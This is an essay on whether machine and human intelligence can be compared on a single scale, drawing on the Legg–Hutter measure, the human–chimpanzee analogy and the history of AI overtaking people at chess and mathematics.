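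Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent's score on the full measure lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no agent can score five times as high as one that scores 0.2. They also describe it as natural to set up the measure so that an agent acting at random scores 0.5, in which case no agent could be even twice as intelligent as random behaviour. A small ratio between scores doesn't mean that two agents are nearly equal, because an agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its score by only a tenth but cuts its shortfall from a perfect score tenfold. Still, the measure can't support claims that machines will be a thousand times as intelligent as people or that intelligence will grow without limit.

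### AIXI, the top of the scale

AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. It begins by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates those probabilities. It then considers the possible sequences of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because an action that reduces its uncertainty tends to increase its expected reward later.

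No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if K were known, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out. Algorithms can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues report that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. AIXI has the best weighted average across environments but is not the best agent in each one, so a specialist can beat it on a particular set of tests.

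The scale has a top, but nobody knows where people stand on it. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the brain specialises in processing signals from human sense organs, and wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. They can place a few simple agents. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because the table is useful in many environments and Deep Blue in only one. Excelling at a complicated task adds almost nothing to the sum, since an environment with a K of 100 has a weight of less than one part in 10^30. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this bias towards simple environments and proposes comparing agents with one another instead of giving each a number, though the comparisons are even harder to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal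 Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

A deeper difficulty is that the weights depend on the reference computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. If a different reference computer needed 5 bits for the first environment in the table and 2 bits for the second, agent B would win by 0.267 to 0.079. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change like this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer was simple.

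Leike and Hutter later proved how much the score can depend on the choice of reference computer. Any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice. Under other choices, AIXI, the supposed ideal, scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. They therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". Their examples use contrived computers, and a convincing account of which computers are natural would solve much of the problem, but the one serious attempt at such an account had failed when they wrote. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still lists the choice of computer as a problem that may matter in practice.

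### The case against a single line

In his essay, Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. Zoologists have no measurement that would settle the order. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. They imagine listing every type of cognitive task, scoring a system on each, weighting the tasks by importance and combining the results into one number. The formula could even penalise serious incompetence, so that brilliance at chess would not make up for failure at everything else. If one such formula, Model X, gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be another, Model Y, that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The table of three environments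 is a small example, with Legg–Hutter weights as Model X and equal weights as Model Y.

One reply is that general intelligence might be a real capacity of the mind, which the tests detect imperfectly. Legg and Hutter report wide agreement that standard tests, properly used, all measure roughly the same thing in people and predict academic performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any such unified capacity exists. They point out that picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and that it is not obvious that this belongs under the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Even if test results correlate in people, they may not correlate in other minds. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody takes this alone as proof of human-level general intelligence. A machine might do well because its makers trained it on puzzles of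 that kind, which is not how most people get high scores.

Machines can therefore perform far above people on some tasks and below them on others. Schneider's "savant" systems are uneven in this way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote her as saying that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to match a normal human, even after engineers had fixed their weaknesses. So machines may never go through a stage at which they resemble people, and Schneider warns that anyone waiting for that stage as a sign of approaching superintelligence might be caught off guard.

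Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such minds "strange intelligence", and they use the idea against sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Researchers can make a neural network mislabel an image by altering it in ways that no person would notice. If intelligence lay on a single line, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would put the network far below people. But experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that networks respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

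Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that savant systems are much likelier than a general superintelligence, and that people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. These predictions don't follow from the argument about scales. Intelligence could have many dimensions and people could still fall behind machines on all of them, just as a home computer from 1985 is behind a modern one on every dimension. How long people keep an advantage depends on which tasks machines master, and particular weaknesses can disappear quickly. Schneider's example of a basic task that chatbots failed was counting, and the chatbots she had in mind included Llama 2, a model from 2023.

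Kelly also observes that machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and precision cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The comparison is meant to reassure, but industry replaced most human muscle without building a machine that could do everything. A collection of savant systems could likewise outperform people at every task on a list, provided that each task had at least one system good at it and something sent the work to the right system.

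### Whether people are general

The disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, meaning that their architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting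 and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Some arithmetic supports this claim. A rule that answers yes or no to every string of 50 bits can require a table of 2^50 entries, about a quadrillion. Most such rules have no much shorter description, so no brain could learn them.

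Every physical system, including a computer, can handle only a vanishingly small share of all possible problems, so that share can't distinguish people from superintelligent machines. Hassabis's sense of "general" doesn't distinguish them either, because a home computer from 1985 could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and storage. Both meanings of "general" are defensible, but neither gives a useful scale for comparing intelligence.

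Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem counts against a machine that is best at every possible task, but not against one that is better than people at everything people care about, which is close to what they propose as the field's goal. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed people at any important thing that people do, and could also do things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks. Time has a true zero, so for any one task it makes sense to say that a machine learns ten times as fast as a person. An overall figure would again require weighting the tasks, this time by importance.

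### 33 million times more intelligent

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion, but he challenges the size of the numbers. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

Few people would accept this figure, and Thorstad makes two demands of anyone who does. They should explain what "intelligence" means if it has already increased that much. They should then show that intelligence in this sense supports the singularity claim, for example that a machine with twice as much of it would be twice as good at designing machines, or that one with a thousand times the human amount would have extraordinary powers. Meeting only one of these demands is easy. Defining intelligence as transistor count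 makes the figure of 33 million true, but a high transistor count implies very little about what a machine can do.

Thorstad prefers to say that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He cites results in which exponentially growing computing power brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. But whether the gains are linear also depends on the scale. A fixed gain in Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. Kelly, who made a similar complaint in 2017, asked Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of exponential growth, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, each of which takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms to reach, so he too counted intelligence in equal steps.

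Thorstad's challenge succeeds against claims that machines will be some number of times more intelligent than people, at least until someone meets both demands. It has less force against claims that specify which tasks machines will do better than people and by how much.

### Superiority without a scale

If one system does better than another on every task in a list, it ranks higher under any weighting that gives every task a positive weight. Model X and Model Y may give different scores, but both must rank the same system higher. The ranking can also survive a few exceptions. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that a machine leads people by at least 0.5 on every task but one, where it scores 0 and they score 1. The machine still has the higher weighted average as long as that task carries less than a third of the total weight. The critique of linear models is therefore strongest for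 systems with very uneven abilities, and it weakens as those systems improve on their weakest tasks.

A machine can be better than people at everything only if "everything" leaves out some environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards one forever for its choice and never rewards the other. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner points at one $10 note after another, asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note for each yes. In the thirteenth round, he shoots anyone who answers yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, while a much less intelligent one might say no and survive.

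Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". They admit that a strict version of this restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. They can accept that because their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal", and their working standard for superintelligence is comparison with large groups of experts. They also acknowledge that real systems may have uneven abilities even if the ideal measure rises smoothly with computing power. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that a list of human interests is anthropocentric, since a dolphin's list would be different. That is a sound objection to using the list to define intelligence, but the tasks people care about are the right ones to compare when asking whether machines could outdo people at science, business or war.

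Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, also don't rely on a single scale of intelligence. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No". They accept that more computing power may not always produce smarter AI and that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is still "a clear and qualitative gap" between people and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and people. This is a sound reply to the claim that the lack of a single scale rules out superintelligence, but it shows only that such a gap is possible. How much the comparison suggests about machines depends on what separates people from chimpanzees.

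## The comparison with humans and chimpanzees

The last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees lived some six million years ago. One line of its descendants has since landed on the Moon, and the other fishes for termites with sticks. People who expect machines to leave humanity far behind often cite this contrast as a precedent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A modest biological change separated people from other apes.
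2. That change produced a vast difference in what the two can do.
3. Machines can differ from people by at least as much as people differ from other apes.
4. So we should expect a difference in achievement at least as vast between machines and people.

To reach the conclusion from these premises, we also have to assume that the change in the brain by itself caused most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that a further change would have a similar effect. Most of the dispute is about these two assumptions.

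### Three times the neurons

The human brain is an estimated three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. It has about three times as many neurons, roughly 86 billion compared with an estimated 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* In the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning, humans have only about twice as many neurons as chimpanzees. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortical count at 16 billion, and the chimpanzee estimate comes from *The elephant brain in numbers*.

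| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | over 250 billion | 5.6 billion |

These numbers are rough. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the human total and that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, people have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many neurons. In each of three studies of the human cortex, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest, a ratio as large as that between an average person and a chimpanzee. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but it makes it hard to believe that the number of cortical neurons alone separates the species.

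The layout of the brain changed even less than its size. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region, at the front of the cortex and often regarded as the seat of human reason, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The human brain also has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. A small genetic change might account for much of the growth. In laboratory-grown brain tissue, one phase of cell division in neural precursors lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 hours in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight differences in gene regulation may help explain the larger human brain by prolonging growth before birth.

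The first premise is therefore accurate about anatomy. It is much less clear whether the change in how neurons connect and compute was also modest, and this may matter more. According to the December 2025 paper *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that raw neuron counts explain cognitive performance is ambiguous even in primates, the best-studied group.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record

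Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better algorithms (ways for the brain to process information). Because selection can change the size of an organ quickly, he argues, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, had been enough.

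Yudkowsky uses the history of human evolution to estimate how hard it is to improve a mind. He puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at about 1.8 million. If each improvement were much harder to find than the last, the second step should have taken longer. He infers that returns did not diminish sharply as intelligence increased to the human level, and he sees no reason why they should start to do so just above it.

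His second argument is based on the growth of the brain. A human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 percent, and extra thinking had little value, the brain should have shrunk and freed the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so he concludes that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

A critic could reply that the second step was harder but that selection for intelligence had become more intense. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of half a million, a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent has a 6 percent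 chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If mutations for intelligence had become much less valuable, evolution would have become extremely slow, however strongly circumstances favoured clever individuals.

However, the formula measures reproductive success, and the question is about ability. Yudkowsky concedes that reproductive success can increase much more than ability does. For example, if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverest, tiny gains in ability would bring large gains in offspring, and the fossils would look the same as if the gains in ability had been large.

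He also considers whether a very improbable step in evolution might look easy in hindsight, because people can only look back on a planet where intelligence did evolve. But if intelligence required several such steps, then on planets where all of them happened, they should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's past. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short a part of Earth's billions of years to contain one, so any such step probably came earlier.

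Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence is that a single species now dominates through its intelligence. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has far better poison than all the rest. If intelligence had diminishing returns, he expects that rivals would have nearly caught up. Some did, including Neanderthals, who may have had slightly larger brains than ours and who interbred with our ancestors. The present lack of rivals might also be because once one species began to accumulate knowledge, its lead could grow without further improvement in its brain.

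### One chimpanzee beside one person

Chimpanzees and people seem closer in ability when researchers test them individually. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did far better on problems about the social world. The comparison is limited because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental growth to come. But it suggests that the early human advantage lies in dealing with others, including learning from them.

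The best-known case of a chimpanzee beating people is Ayumu, who lived at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that after seeing five numerals on a screen for 210 milliseconds, Ayumu could touch their masked positions in ascending order about 79 percent of the time. None of the nine people tested came close. Many writers still repeat the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, usually based on this report.

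But Ayumu had practised over many sessions, and the people had not practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). In *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (2024), a history of the dispute, the economist Jason Collins recounts that Cook and Wilson then trained two students who did better than Ayumu. The primatologist Frans de Waal objects in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, an excerpt from a 2016 book, that the trained people matched Ayumu only on five numerals, whereas Ayumu remembered up to nine with 80 percent accuracy. Matsuzawa limited his own claim to "one type of memory test".

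Ayumu's skill is real, but it is poor evidence about working memory as a whole. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind, give or take one, and an adult human seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees level with four- or five-year-old children. A foraging task that needs little training gave a somewhat higher estimate, similar to that for seven-year-olds, according to Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*.

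With enough training, chimpanzees can also match people at putting numerals in order. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) taught six chimpanzees to touch two-digit numerals in ascending order. One chimpanzee, Pal, who came to the test booth on 498 days during the study, reached 100 percent accuracy. The six people in the comparison had no special training but had used numerals all their lives.

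De Waal sees such results as signs of continuity between apes and people and mocks the idea that evolution "stopped at the human head". That view supports the first premise of the analogy, which requires the difference in minds to be small. It also makes the second premise more puzzling. If a chimpanzee performs like a child of four, five or seven on many tests, the minds tested differ far less than a termite stick and a Moon rocket do.

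### Three hundred thousand years without a rocket

Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, the earliest known remains of *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports that their brain volumes already fall within the present-day range. People have farmed for only about ten thousand years and have had steam engines for about three hundred. So for more than 95 percent of the species' history, people with brains of modern size lived without agriculture or physics.

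Brain shape changed later. The Moroccan braincases are long rather than round, and *From fossils to mind* notes that only fossils less than 35,000 years old fall within today's range of shapes. The brain's organisation may therefore have kept evolving. By Yudkowsky's formula, a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs 875 generations to spread, or about 22,000 years at 25 years each, so there was time for a few useful genes to spread. But genes can't explain much of what happened after 1700, because people had spacecraft within twelve generations, too few for such a gene to spread.

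Vinding builds on this delay in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calling the analogy deceptive. Vinding argues that individual people differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate well within their groups. These differences made possible two much larger ones, symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. The larger differences developed between early and modern humans, over thousands of years of cultural change, rather than between chimpanzees and early humans.

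### Steps from zero to one

Vinding's main objection is that the human advances over chimpanzees in science and technology were steps from zero to one, which can happen only once. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people have theories that predict the motions of the planets so accurately that a better mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists can discover evolution by natural selection only once. Likewise, a species that harvests no energy beyond its food can start to do so only once, and after that it can only harvest more. On this view, a machine could extend human science and technology a long way and still not be as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

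Biologists use the term cumulative culture for the process in which each generation keeps the knowledge and tools of the last and improves them. Chimpanzees have traditions and some teaching, but researchers have found no sign of this accumulation beyond tools with three parts, according to *The origins of human cumulative culture*. Human culture, by contrast, generally can't be recreated from scratch.

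Chimpanzees may have some cumulative culture rather than none. After more than thirty years of studies in the wild, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that their techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites appear to have accumulated over time. Chimpanzees at different sites seem to have added local refinements to a shared repertoire. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that this history is inferred, since nobody observed it. If Boesch is right, humans went from a very small amount of cumulative culture to a very large one, which makes a further increase easier to imagine.

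The "zero to one" argument is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on how we measure the step. Going from 0 to 1 is an infinite increase as a ratio, but going from 1 to 1,000 is 999 times as large as a difference. Any new ability, such as powered flight, also looks like a step from zero if we describe it narrowly enough. Vinding's examples do show that some gains are exhausted, since nobody can greatly improve an eclipse prediction that is already correct to the second. But they don't show that this is true of science as a whole, and the open problems that AI systems solved this year suggest that it isn't true of at least mathematics.

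### What the culture objection leaves standing

Yudkowsky considered this objection seven years before Vinding's essay and worked through several rounds of replies to it. He grants that it has some force, because humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The Moon landing was therefore possible partly because of large numbers and language, and to that extent it is weaker evidence about individual brains.

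His first reply is that culture depends on cognition. If a device could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees, he says, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Biologists disagree about how much culture depends on cognition. Some think culture may accumulate through social transmission itself, without special cognitive abilities, a possibility that *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* contrasts with the more familiar view. Others hold that brains and culture drove each other's growth, as *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* proposes in a formal model. Having more to learn from others makes a larger brain more worthwhile, and larger brains produce more to learn. If so, it is a mistake to credit culture instead of the brain.

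The second reply is that machines can pass on knowledge faster than people, who rely on talking, writing and years of schooling. A machine can copy a learned skill to another machine of the same design, and engineers can run thousands of copies of their best one. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold of communication.

He then raises an objection to his own reply: most of the benefit of sharing knowledge might come from the first 1 percent of it. A thousand individuals who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, while a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. He answers with the printing press, which only made sharing easier among people who could already speak and write. Yet the industrial revolution followed, and its returns seem to have been larger than those of speech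 or writing. This is suggestive, but the steam engine came three centuries after the press, and much else changed in between.

Yudkowsky's last reply is that there may be thresholds nobody has crossed. Every discovery is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people have kept making new discoveries. People can't rewrite the code of their own minds, expand onto additional hardware or carry out a billion reasoning steps without error. Any of these abilities might matter as much as language did, or very little. We can't learn which from the history of apes, because no ape or person has ever had them.

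### A chimpanzee, a person without culture and a scientist

It would be unethical to raise a person who learned no language, tools or customs from anyone, so we can only infer what such a person could do. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* suggests that, if healthy, the person would at least find uses for sticks and stones that wild apes have found. The person might have better memory and planning than a chimpanzee, but the evidence for that comes entirely from people who grew up with culture. In a forest, the chimpanzee might well eat better, since its mother would have shown it how to crack nuts. Comparing only these two individuals would not lead an observer to predict human achievements such as space travel.

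A modern scientist is born with the same kind of brain as the uncultured person but can do far more. The scientist can calculate an orbit, knows what causes infections and can read what strangers discovered centuries ago. Much of this ability depends on things outside the scientist's head. Alone in the same forest, the scientist would still know about germs and how to boil water, but couldn't make a telescope, let alone a rocket.

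A fourth case shows that the brain matters too, though the first three make culture look like nearly everything. The Kyoto chimpanzees grew up among people who taught them patiently. Ai, Ayumu's mother, learned to name colours and objects with symbols and to use the numerals from 0 to 9. That is impressive for a chimpanzee, but any schoolchild surpasses it within a few years. So a human brain and human culture each have little effect without the other.

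The table gives each case an invented score for what the individual can achieve.

| | Without human culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| **Chimpanzee brain** | 1 | 2 |
| **Human brain** | 3 | 1,000 |

The gap, from 1 to 1,000, is 999 points. If we change the brain first, it adds 2 points and culture adds the other 997, so the brain accounts for 0.2 percent of the gap. If we add culture first, it adds 1 point and the brain adds 998, or 99.9 percent. Both calculations are correct. The effect of each factor depends on whether the other is already present, so the gap can't be divided into one share due to the individual brain and another due to culture.

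For machines, the second order of events is the relevant one, because human culture already exists and language models learn from an enormous store of human writing. Vinding is right that better brains alone did not put people on the Moon, but a better mind that arrived today could draw on that culture too. But nearly all the 998 points come from being able to use human culture at all, which people can already do. A mind better than a human one would need a third row in the table, and the first two rows don't indicate whether its score would be 1,100 or a million.

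### What one precedent can support

The third premise, that machines can differ from people by as much as people differ from other apes, is easy to satisfy if the difference is in hardware. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, and at that rate AI developers gain a factor of three in roughly six months. Progress in AI has been very fast, but nobody thinks each new generation of models is as far ahead of the last as people are ahead of chimpanzees, so the size of a physical change is a poor guide to the size of its effects.

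If we measure the difference in algorithms instead, we have nothing to count. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this problem by comparing evolution with engineering. People share most of their brain architecture with chimpanzees, so he describes human intelligence as the icing on a cake. He thinks anyone who can build the cake should manage the icing soon afterwards, and he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a machine at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. But engineers have not followed evolution's order. They have built systems that prove theorems and rewrite large programs without first building one that can do everything an ape can. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he noted that chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other human abilities. The time evolution took to get from one kind of ape to another is therefore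 a poor guide to how long engineers will take to develop more capable machines.

The analogy shows that a very large gap in achievement can open between related minds without a new kind of organ. Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight, mostly by enlarging and adjusting what apes already had. This case is a challenge to the view that small differences between minds must always have small effects.

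The comparison can't establish how large the next gap would be, since the human lead over chimpanzees has grown enormously in ten thousand years with hardly any change in the brain. It also can't establish how likely such a gap is, which would require knowing how often comparable improvements in brains have led to little. There are some possible examples. Neanderthals had large brains, fire and hand-axes, and they died out. *Homo sapiens* spent most of its existence as one hunting and gathering species among several. Machines might skip that delay because they would start with the writing, mathematics and factories that people have already made, but the people they are supposed to surpass have these too.

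## How wide the human range is, and how far machines have passed it

The comparison with chimpanzees does not show how far machines could surpass people, but a related prediction is easier to test. If the least and most gifted people have almost the same brain, an AI that catches up with the least gifted might very soon overtake the most gifted. Machines have now crossed the human range, the span of ability from the weakest to the strongest human performers, on a number of tasks, and we know roughly how long they took.

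### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known picture of this idea appears in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, a blog post from May 2008. In everyday life, he wrote, people imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. His own line is much longer, and a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near its left end, with the two men close together. He considered the difference in their brain design tiny, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most a few "engine tweaks". When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

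The picture suggests that there is a lot of room above Einstein, and also that AI would need little time to get from one man to the other. These are separate claims, and the post is mostly about the first. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long the crossing would take. He added that the crossing took less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, which is about five years.

### Better and worse copies of one design

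*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Katja Grace, 2015) argues that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that machines will cross the range of human intelligence quickly. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a new car that can't yet keep up with the slowest of them shouldn't expect it to go fast soon after it first crawls. An afternoon of tinkering may fix a rocket car with a broken fuel tank because it already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, while the new car contains none of that work. Likewise, the most intelligent people may be better copies of the human design rather than examples of a better design.

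Grace also notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, but this was no sign that it was about to quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is what matters. Grace agreed and replied that brains can have similar structures but still differ in important ways.

Harmful mutations alone could produce a wide range of ability, because new ones arise in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each child is born with one new mutation that slightly impairs the brain, and that each such mutation lowers reproductive success by 1 percent. The population settles at an average of 100 mutations per person, because at that point selection removes them as fast as they arise. By chance, some people will carry 80 and others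 120, and their abilities will differ accordingly. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so the spread among people is little evidence of that difficulty.

Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a quick crossing, but it isn't evidence for a slow one. The reader who raised the point about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design. Grace thought it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design and only broken copies of it. Language models have since come closer to that situation than this reply suggests, because for years developers trained much the same kind of network at larger and larger sizes, and the larger ones did better.

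### How long machines took

Human performance varies widely on many tasks. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. Differences in training and motivation may explain some of this variation.

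The history of game-playing programs gives a more direct test.

| Game | Stretch of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Novice to world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range | About 25 years |
| Backgammon | Weak play to superhuman play | About 20 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | Lower champion level to above the best | 2 to 3 years |

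The *Jeopardy!* figure covers only the top of the range. AI Impacts would be surprised if the whole range were less than four times as wide, which would mean at least a decade. Most of the list is board games, which AI Impacts acknowledges as a limitation.

How quickly machines seem to have passed humans at Go depends on when we start counting. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children with large handicaps to beating everyone, but only six months to get from never having won a professional game to "overwhelming world champion." Someone who paid attention only when professionals began to lose would have seen almost exactly what Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

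### What a lead of 700 Elo points means

Chess has the best scale for measuring how far machines have gone beyond the human range. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings, D. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 200 points below an opponent should take about 24 percent of the game points, one rated 400 below about 9 percent, and one rated 700 below about 1.7 percent, which is equivalent to one draw and 28 losses in every 29 games.

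Vinding gives chess ratings of around 300 for an early beginner, 800 for a novice and 2,000 to 2,199 for an "Expert". Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. At his peak, Carlsen was therefore about 700 points below perfect play, roughly as far as an Expert is below him, and more than 2,500 points above the beginner. The human range in chess is much wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's drawing.

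The ceiling exists because chess games can end in draws. If a strong player can sometimes draw against even a perfect opponent, the formula limits how much higher that opponent's rating can be. Lists that rate programs mostly on games against one another now put the best, such as Stockfish, at around 3600 or higher. This doesn't mean that they play perfectly, because the programs rarely play rated games against people, so their ratings are only roughly comparable with Carlsen's, and the estimate for perfect play is also uncertain.

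Chess machines lead the best human player by 700 rating points. That is much less than the 2,500 points between a beginner and the champion, but the champion would still need dozens of games to get a single draw. If other fields resembled chess, machines could become unbeatable even if their lead over the best human were much smaller than the best human's lead over a beginner.

### From a school contest to Navier–Stokes in 42 months

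Machines improved much faster at mathematics than at chess. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's score on the AMC 10, an American contest for pupils in tenth grade and below, as 30 out of 150, less than the 37.5 awarded for leaving every answer blank. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave that model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, as 98 percent.

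On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, count this as solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, and the Lean community certified it as correct. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Some people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems this year had no formal training in mathematics, so the expertise must have come mainly from the machine.

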